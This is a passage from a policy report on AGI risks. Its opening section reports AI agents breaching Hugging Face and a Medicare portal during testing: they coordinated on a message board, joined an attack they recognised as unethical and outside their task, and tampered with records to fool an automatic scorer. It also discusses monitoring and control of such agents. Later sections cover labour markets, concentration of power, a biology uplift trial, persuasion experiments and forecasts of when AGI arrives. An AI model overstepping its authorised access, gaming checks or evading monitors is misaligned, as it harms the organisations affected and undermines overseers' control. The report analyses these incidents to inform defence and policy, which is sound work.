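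In later, more informative experiments, OpenAI ran the models with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. Their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some cases. The company also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results suggest that ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the harm. However, the results are OpenAI's own, and the company had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors. They may do less well against new kinds of behaviour.

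Even a hundredfold improvement leaves some risk when a company runs many agents. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would try to break out of a test. A hundredfold reduction would still leave 10. In July, a single agent started the message board that 1,200 eventually used. Better set-ups should therefore make such incidents much rarer without ending them, and developers need monitoring that can catch the first few agents.

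It is harder to establish whether the agents acted against clear instructions. An agent that ignores an explicit prohibition has a different fault from one that oversteps a limit nobody stated. In the Hugging Face case the technical restrictions were plain, and the agents' reasoning shows that they understood them. One agent wrote that its task covered the test program and not Hugging Face. It paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

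A leaky test environment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why most of them carried on after recognising that they shouldn't. That behaviour is the best evidence that the set-up does not explain everything. The Medicare case also supports this conclusion, since the agent had an ordinary research task that did not involve hacking. OpenAI said the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". That is weaker than Bengio's "contrary to instructions", because an action can be unauthorised without being prohibited.

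The evidence that the danger grows with generality is weaker. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the July activity. Most of the rest came from an unreleased model of comparable scale, which the reviewers describe as highly persistent. Unless OpenAI ran far more agents of the second model, the difference suggests that training matters more than size. OpenAI found that this model's cheating and unauthorised communication increased during one of its training runs. If training can create such habits, different training may be able to remove them. But a more general agent would have more ways to act on any that remained.

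The agents' behavior also fell well short of the loss of control that people fear most. They tampered with records to fool an automatic scorer but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to prevent the transfer of private data. Most of the activity faded as the agents' runs ended.

### Planning for loss of control

Security planners can prepare for the next incident without settling this dispute. In its annual report in October, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber agency, listed "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" as a new danger, separate from criminals and foreign states, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

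A separate category for AI incidents is useful because it determines who takes charge. Australia's crisis framework assigns each kind of hazard a lead minister and a plan, but Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that AI incidents don't fit neatly under any of them. The closest match is cyber incidents, which the framework defines as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. That definition covers the Medicare breach but might not cover an agent that used its own valid login to place 10,000 unwanted orders for medicine, although an affected hospital would need help just as urgently.

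Organisations that run agents can limit the damage in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told them in July to set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do, record their actions, raise an alarm at unauthorised behaviour and keep a way to halt them. These measures apply to software that already has permission to be inside their systems, whereas a plan built around human intruders would concentrate on keeping them out.

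They would not have helped Services Australia, which was not running the agent that entered its portal. An organisation in that position can only defend itself as it would against people, by repairing its flaws, watching for intruders and limiting what any one of them can reach. But it can no longer assume that having nothing worth stealing makes it safe, since the Medicare agent was looking for spending statistics.

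## What would general systems change for work, power and relations between states?

Many of the possible effects of AGI have little to do with computer security. In his testimony to the US Senate in March 2025, Mitre named five national security problems that AGI might cause:

- One country might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables all of an enemy's defences at once.
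- The balance of national power might shift as armed forces adopt AGI and their old strengths lose value.
- Non-experts might make weapons of mass destruction because a system explains each step to them.
- An artificial entity might become independent enough to count as an actor in world affairs.
- The race to build AGI might start the kind of conflict that each side hoped to deter.

Mitre's examples of shifting power include the contest between hiding and finding. Nuclear-armed submarines, for instance, deter attack partly because no enemy can find them all. A system that could recognise their traces in huge amounts of sensor data would weaken that deterrent even if nobody built a new weapon. An artificial entity that acts independently seems further off, since even the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly stopped when their runs ended.

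Mitre has also warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a government that restricted access to its best model to keep it from terrorists would also hide it from rival governments, which might then assume the worst.

Mitre took the list from a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, and it reflects the concerns of defence officials. It leaves out job losses, rulers or companies gaining power over citizens, and machines that are more persuasive than people, all of which could happen without a foreign enemy.

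### Work

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue that people stayed employed and real wages rose through earlier waves of technology because human ability is general. That generality lets workers change jobs, but changing jobs helps less when a system takes over many occupations at once.

Suppose an economy has ten occupations with ten workers each. If machines take over one occupation, the other nine have to grow by about 11% to absorb everyone who lost a job. If machines take over six, the remaining four have to grow by 150%. Displaced workers would compete for those jobs and push down wages, so electricians and care workers could lose income even if no machine could do their work.

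Nothing on this scale has happened yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University studied the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees per month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could plausibly do. They found no widespread job losses. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment had grown by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall.

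Between 2022 and 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it for help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge learned from books, which is most of what a beginner has to offer, more easily than judgement gained from experience.

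They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, and other economists have proposed different causes. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Others blame remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They point out that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Software developers and management consultants rank high on both measures, while electricians and janitors rank low on both. A study that looks only at AI exposure may therefore attribute an effect of remote work to AI.

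When Lambert and Schindler analysed remote work and AI separately, each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were beginners. When they analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained but most of the effect of AI disappeared. Their explanation is that beginners are harder to supervise remotely and learn less from colleagues they rarely see. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, which fits this explanation. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

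Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for other differences between occupations. For remote work, they used Lambert and Schindler's own measure. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth, before and after the adjustments.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
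|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little. Education explains about half, and with all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. However, adjusting for education may remove part of the effect of AI, because AI may do the most harm in occupations that rely on formal education. The disagreement with Lambert and Schindler also remains, partly because they measured something different, the share of hires going to beginners. Their data end in 2025.

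Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Its researchers say that demographic change and longer education may also have contributed. Eurofound, a European Union agency, examined where people actually use AI in 27 countries and found no disproportionate effect on the young. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) describes both studies and reports that the share of newly hired young Europeans entering occupations with high AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025.

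*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Statistics Canada found no broad effect. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for young Canadians fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a similar point about the United States, where unemployment has risen among young people without degrees as well as among graduates, who are more exposed to AI.

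AI may therefore be making it harder to get a first office job in some countries, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the Stanford figures, the decline in exposed occupations reduced total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 percentage points, but growth in other occupations offset about 4 of those points. Young Americans could still mostly find different jobs, as displaced workers have done before, but a general system that could do those jobs too would remove that option.

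The best economic objection is that people can keep working even if machines are better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce $100 of legal advice or $20 of filing. If computing is scarce, companies will use all of it for legal advice and pay a person up to $20 an hour to do the filing. This argument is sound, but the work it guarantees may not pay enough to live on. If computing became so plentiful that an hour cost $2, nobody would pay a person more than $2 an hour for the same filing.

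### Concentration of power

Rulers and company directors depend on other people to carry out their decisions. A president who wants to spy on the opposition needs engineers to intercept messages, analysts to read them and officials to hide the cost. Any of these people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If an AI system did most of their work, the president would need far fewer people to cooperate.

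If an illegal plan needs 200 people, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that nobody does is less than 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). If the plan needs only 10 people, the chance rises to 82% (0.98¹⁰). The true figures would be different because people influence each other. One brave official may encourage others, or fear may keep everybody quiet. But a plan that needs fewer people generally has fewer chances to fail.

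Governments also need their citizens for revenue. Most governments tax people's earnings, so they have an interest in keeping the population educated, healthy and willing to work. If a few AI companies produced most of a country's income, the government could get its revenue from them and would have less reason to listen to everyone else. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue.

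Narrow AI has only part of this effect. A face-recognition system can replace the guards who watch security cameras, but the government still needs people to investigate suspects, prepare cases and keep the accounts. A general system could replace many of these employees at once. It would not replace the police officers who make arrests, or the soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd, unless robots improved as well. Soldiers have sometimes decided the outcome of a revolution by refusing to fire, and they could still refuse if the system could do only cognitive work.

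Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. This would help, but AI refusals are less reliable than people's for two reasons. First, copies of one model tend to behave alike. At the height of the Hugging Face attack, for example, nearly all the active agents joined in. If 200 copies each have a 2% chance of refusing but all make the same decision, the chance that any of them refuses is still only 2%. Second, whoever controls the model's training can remove its refusals more quickly than a ruler could retrain a civil service.

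No government or company has yet replaced most of its staff with AI, so the evidence for this risk is indirect. But a system could create the risk without superhuman ability if it did ordinary office work reliably and never objected.

### Biological weapons

Most people who might want to kill on a large scale lack the skills to do it with biology. Mitre's "malicious mentor" would make up for this, so the important question is how much AI helps a beginner in a real laboratory.

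*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial isn't known to cause disease.

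The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, although this difference could be due to chance. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have made success less likely.

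The main result is only weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is stronger evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent virologists.

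The participants had some advantages over a real attacker, because they had a fully equipped laboratory with all the materials and could do the tasks separately instead of completing a whole project. They were also at a disadvantage, because they couldn't ask anyone for help or study at home, and many made little use of the models. In the AI group, for example, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

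The models have also changed since 2025, and the participants' difficulties suggest where better ones would help most. Few people assembled the DNA correctly, and the models often gave them wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. These were mistakes in reasoning, so a more capable model might not make them. A system limited to cognitive work might still be able to teach laboratory skills. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment, but growing cells, which experts expected to be difficult because it takes practice, was easier than they had predicted.

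A more general system could also connect the separate parts of the work by planning the project, interpreting photographs of failed experiments and tracing a later problem to an early mistake. The attacker would still need equipment, materials and a place to work, and suppliers or the police might notice. These obstacles are the main reason to doubt that better advice would be enough.

Developers' statements about newer models are hard to compare with the trial. Hong and colleagues note that most public studies have tested planning or finding information rather than laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, were very small or short. Hong and colleagues also warn that written tests may exaggerate how useful a model is to beginners, because experts write the questions and beginners may not recognise a wrong answer. A developer who calls a model dangerous or safe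 should therefore say whether the assessment applies to beginners or to trained teams, and whether anyone tested the model in a laboratory. A model that gives beginners little help could still be valuable to a state weapons programme with skilled staff.

### Persuasion

A political campaign can show the same advertisement to millions of people, but it has needed volunteers or paid staff to talk with each of them. AI can hold millions of these conversations, but until recently it was unclear whether it could be as convincing as a skilled person.

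*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford, published the first version as a preprint in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

In the first three experiments, people rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI model or a person who tried to change their mind. The researchers did not tell them which it was. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with the control group, AI shifted opinions by about 13 points.

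| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI beat debaters who included four world champions, even though they chose the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters were then invited to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but those who came back still trailed it by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed the assigned view, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person came from.

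AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers forced the AI to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Persuaders who made more claims were more convincing, whether or not the claims were true. People could hardly tell who was giving them false information.

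The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

Most of these effects did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation just before an election could still matter, but lasting influence would probably require repeated contact. Hackenburg and colleagues have not tested whether repetition makes the effects last.

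The conditions were also unusual because researchers paid participants to sit through a long conversation with a stranger, while most people ignore political messages. Getting people's attention may matter more to a campaign than having a better argument. Friends, doctors and others whom people already trust may also be more persuasive than the strangers in these experiments.

These results don't depend on AGI, since they came from general-purpose models that the public could already use. Greater generality would mainly help with the rest of the campaign. A system could identify undecided voters, start conversations, remember what each person cared about and return over several months with new arguments. This might stop the effects from fading, but nobody has shown that it would.

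Better persuasion could also concentrate power. Hackenburg and colleagues note that rich campaigns might buy the best systems, and that the companies supplying them could decide which positions the systems will argue for. Even if both sides in an election had equal access, the supplier could favour one of them. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with large ones. The effect on power depends largely on how many suppliers there are and whether people can check what the systems tell voters.

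### Conflict before AGI exists

The last of Mitre's five problems could arise before anybody has built AGI, because a government that expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to act before that happens.

A government worried about a rival's progress towards general AI could first try theft. A trained model is a computer file, so a spy who copied it could give another country the result of years of work. Sabotage, such as corrupting training data or cutting the power to a data centre, might delay the rival. A government that thought neither was enough might attack the data centres with missiles. Countries have done similar things for other reasons. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it began operating.

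A simple calculation shows why belief can be enough. Let p be the probability that the rival will soon gain a decisive lead, L the harm this would do, q the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C the expected cost of sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. A government that only compares these amounts will choose sabotage if

p × q × L > C.

If the harm is 100, the cost is 10 and sabotage has a 50% chance of working, sabotage looks worthwhile once the government believes there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will gain a decisive lead. The result depends on what the government believes, even if the rival is not actually close to AGI. Generality lowers the threshold by raising the potential harm. An AI system that improved only one kind of weapon would do limited harm to the government's position, but one that improved espionage, weapons design, industry and military planning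 together might do four times as much. The threshold would then fall to 5%.

Governments would have to estimate that probability with very little information. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold for AGI as unknown and possibly unknowable. Experts with access to GPT-6 Astra could not agree whether it was AGI, so a foreign intelligence service would have even more trouble judging a secret model from satellite pictures of a data centre. The leading country could promise not to use its advantage, but its rivals could not hold it to that promise once it had become much stronger.

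Precautions might make matters worse. A country that feared theft would hide its research, so its rivals would find it harder to rule out that it was close to AGI. A country that feared sabotage might hurry to finish before an attack. Mitre compares the danger to the nuclear arms race. That race led to several crises but no nuclear war between the superpowers, so such a competition can be dangerous without ending in war.

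There are good reasons to doubt that any country could gain a decisive lead. Competitors have so far stayed close behind the leading developers, and even the best open-weight model that AISI tested was only months behind in cyber ability. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power also applies to armies, which would need time to buy equipment, change their plans and train people to benefit from a better model. A country with hidden nuclear weapons could still retaliate, so a rival could attack safely only if it were almost certain of finding them all.

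The strongest argument that a state could gain a decisive lead is that a lead of a few months might grow if AI greatly accelerated AI research. This is uncertain, but a frightened government might not wait to find out. Doubts about a decisive lead therefore make conflict less likely only if leaders on both sides share them.

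## Why do governments treat the date of AGI as uncertain?

The UK's AISI and the experts who advise governments internationally describe a range of possibilities for when AGI might arrive and don't name a year. Forecasters disagree partly about what counts as AGI and partly about how to predict it. Much of this disagreement remains when they share a definition and look at the same data.

### What official bodies say

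The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls it "plausible" that current progress will lead to systems widely accepted as AGI in the coming years. AISI gives no probability and warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast". It tested more than 30 models over two years. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed over 40%. These results measure past improvement, so they can't show whether it will continue.

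The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has wider backing, since 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. But independent experts led by Bengio wrote it and had full discretion over the content, so it isn't any government's official position. According to the report, by 2030 AI progress could slow or stop, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and there is little agreement about which is most likely. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary for the Australian public, repeats this conclusion. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers the same three possibilities.

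The experts illustrate the range with four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, 2026) presents all four as plausible. This report's description of the last scenario follows a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs a lot of help |
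| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can work on a computer but struggles to learn new skills |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at the cognitive work of remote jobs and pursues broad goals by itself |

The OECD uses passenger aircraft as its historical example of a stall. They became much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots for practical reasons. Its example of a slowdown is antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s because researchers had already made the easy finds. These examples show that rapid progress can end, but not that AI is near such a point. The first scenario, in which progress stops after 2025, is hard to reconcile with what GPT-6 Astra and other models achieved in 2026, although a plateau could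 still begin later.

The European Commission has come closer to naming a year. In May 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that officials negotiating the EU's current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, in a speech that Negele and colleagues quote. She was arguing for a budget that could respond quickly, and added that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

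This is weak evidence of an official forecast, since approaching human reasoning is not the same as matching people at most cognitive work. Three months earlier, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen had said only that "some expect" such models within a year. The Commission eventually released the sources and quotations behind the claim after a freedom of information request by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, according to The National (2025). The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan mentions AGI, but it describes the next generation of models as a possible leap "towards" AGI, which leaves open how far away AGI is.

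The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets policy on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, all of which a government can pursue without a date for AGI. The US government's looser use of "superintelligence" makes official expectations harder to interpret.

Independent researchers have been more willing than governments to give dates. In a study from RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele and colleagues conclude that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or possibly sooner. They don't claim that AGI is likely in that period, but they argue that European policymakers should take the possibility seriously.

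### One survey, two dates

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was a 50% chance by 2116.

Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires businesses to deploy the technology, while the earlier milestone requires only that it exist. That could account for some of the 69-year gap. But jobs consist of tasks, and businesses would have a strong incentive to use machines that did every task better. The wording of the questions probably also affected the answers. Even when surveys use the same definition, different wording can move the date by 10 to 15 years.

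Forecasters also disagree about whether AGI must do physical work. Negele and colleagues suggest that AI could automate AI research first, then the desk work of other sciences, then most cognitive work, and finally physical work. A definition that includes physical work would therefore imply a later date.

In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A shared definition would reduce this confusion, but Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training in the same organisation often still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

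### Surveys of experts

Surveys collect the opinions of people who know the technology, but those people may be unusually optimistic about their own field. They also disagree widely, which a single median would hide. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was by 2040 to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

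In June 2026 the Institute published forecasts for a demanding definition of AGI: a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrived by then, the experts' median date was 2050. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, was 2047.

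Given the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the experts' answers imply that it becomes more likely than not only after 2050. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40%.

### Forecasting platforms

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people submit probabilities and can change them at any time. The site combines the forecasts and scores people when the answer is known. One common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who forecasts 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

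If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

This is lowest when p = q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But they receive a score only when the event happens or the question closes. They soon learn from their mistakes on a question about next month's model release, but they may wait decades on one about AGI.

In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2070. It fell to 2031 by late 2024, then rose to about 2033 in early 2026. In July 2026 it was October 2032. Under the question's definition, AGI must have some robotic ability, such as assembling a scale model. A separate question about "weakly general AI" had a median of August 2028 in July 2026.

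The two RAND studies disagree about how strict the main Metaculus question is. Negele and colleagues call its definition relatively demanding because it includes robotics. Sarma and colleagues think it sets a lower bar than many other definitions, because a forecasting platform has to define AGI by a few things that people can check. Both can be right, since a system might pass every test, including the one for robotics, and still be unable to do most jobs.

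Prediction markets let people bet money on when AGI will arrive, which gives them a reason to be careful, but long waits for payment distort the prices. Suppose a contract bought in 2026 pays $1 in 2040 if AGI exists by then, and an investor who thinks the chance is 60% could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The contract is worth only about 30 cents to that investor (0.60 ÷ 1.05¹⁴). Someone who read that price as a probability would conclude that the investor thinks AGI by 2040 is unlikely. Wealthy traders could also move prices when few people are betting, and some of those traders may own shares in AI companies.

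### Models of computing power

Some forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI would need and when a developer will have that much. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra based such an estimate on the human brain and got a median date of about 2050. Later analyses that used faster growth in computing power and efficiency put the date around 2030.

If AGI needs R units of computing power, the largest models use C, and the amount grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

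log(R ÷ C) ÷ log(g).

Negele and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it, grows about 15-fold a year. The computing power used for training grows fivefold a year, and the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, an AGI that needed 1,000 times today's effective compute would be about 2.6 years away, and one that needed a million times as much would be about 5.1 years away. If effective compute only doubled each year, they would be about 10 and 20 years away.

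The calculation depends on estimates of the brain's computing power, which differ by orders of magnitude, and on forecasts of growth in computing, which also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a 125-fold increase in training compute by 2030 as feasible, but calculates about 3,000-fold if the recent trend continues. Nobody has shown that matching the brain's computing power would produce AGI.

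In 2023 the research organisation Epoch AI compared forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Some forecasts came from explicit models, and others relied more on people's judgement. Negele and colleagues report the results, which combine the forecasts using weights assigned by Epoch's staff.

| Chance of transformative AI | Explicit models | Judgement |
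|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| By 2050 | 27% | 57% |
| By 2100 | 54% | 88% |

The forecasting models gave later dates than people's judgements did, partly because some of the models based the chance of success on the history of research instead of recent progress in AI. People could take new AI systems into account immediately, but they were also more exposed to the excitement around them. The figures are old, so they are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating the date.

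The AI Futures Project uses a demanding target for its forecasts, AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In late 2025 its best-known forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

### Time horizons

METR extrapolates from the time horizons of existing models, mostly on software tasks. It fits a curve to each model's results to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

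From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, and later estimates from AISI and Anthropic were about four months. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, tested in December 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours. Reaching a working month of 160 hours would take about five more doublings, or about 15 months at the fastest of these rates and nearly three years at the slowest.

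| Doubling time | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 months | Late 2028 |
| 4 months | Mid-2027 |
| 89 days | Early 2027 |

A mistake in the starting value matters much less. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That would delay the dates in the table by one to two months.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and testers need both shorter and longer tasks to find it. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours and a model completes 70% of them. Its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but the test can't show whether it is 20 hours or 60. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. The measure therefore became less informative just when governments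 most wanted to know whether progress was accelerating.

A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee. Few employers would accept a model that succeeds only half the time. At an 80% success rate, the best horizon reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was only about 30 minutes, although newer models have improved. The tasks are also tidier than real work, in which instructions are often incomplete and people have to coordinate. A month-long horizon would show that AI could do a lot of software engineering, but not that it could do most cognitive work.

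### Whether present methods are enough

Developers have improved AI largely by using more computing power and data. The gains have followed scaling laws, in which each doubling of an input improves performance by about the same percentage. Some researchers expect further increases in computing power and data to produce AGI by the early 2030s, with only modest changes to today's methods. Others, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan, and that AGI will require a different approach.

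Data could become scarce first. One estimate is that developers will use up all the good, human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. They have partly avoided this problem by having models attempt difficult tasks many times while another program checks the answers. The models learn from their successes and failures, so developers can use more computing power to create more training material.

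This works best if a program can tell a good answer from a bad one, as it often can in mathematics and coding. Negotiations and career advice are harder to check. Negele and colleagues also warn that skills may not transfer. For example, an assistant trained to prepare American tax returns might struggle with European ones. Developers could therefore make rapid progress on the skills that are easiest to measure without getting much closer to a system that can do most jobs.

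Shortages of electricity or money could also slow progress. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total generating capacity. When the international experts wrote their report, the largest training runs cost around $500 million in computing power, and the next generation could cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Investors may not keep paying if revenue is lower than they expected.

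Negele and colleagues examined these limits and found none that would clearly stop progress before AGI. Their finding is a good reason not to dismiss an early date, but it doesn't show that the current approach will lead to AGI. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If models from those runs can reliably handle unfamiliar problems, the case for scaling will be stronger.

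GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 somewhat support that case, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of its improvement came from scale and how much from new methods.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

AGI could arrive much sooner if AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation. Anthropic and OpenAI say this has begun. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. It also said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

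AI can do a large share of a project without speeding it up much. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work instantly, and people do the rest in sequence at their old pace. The project then goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast, which is 1.35 times if f is 26%, 5 times if it is 80%, and 20 times if it is 95%. Most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few human tasks, so small differences of opinion about those tasks can produce very different dates for AGI.

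The remaining tasks may also be the hardest. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and its agents needed human help with over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two open research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they illustrate the difference between writing working code and producing research that specialists accept.

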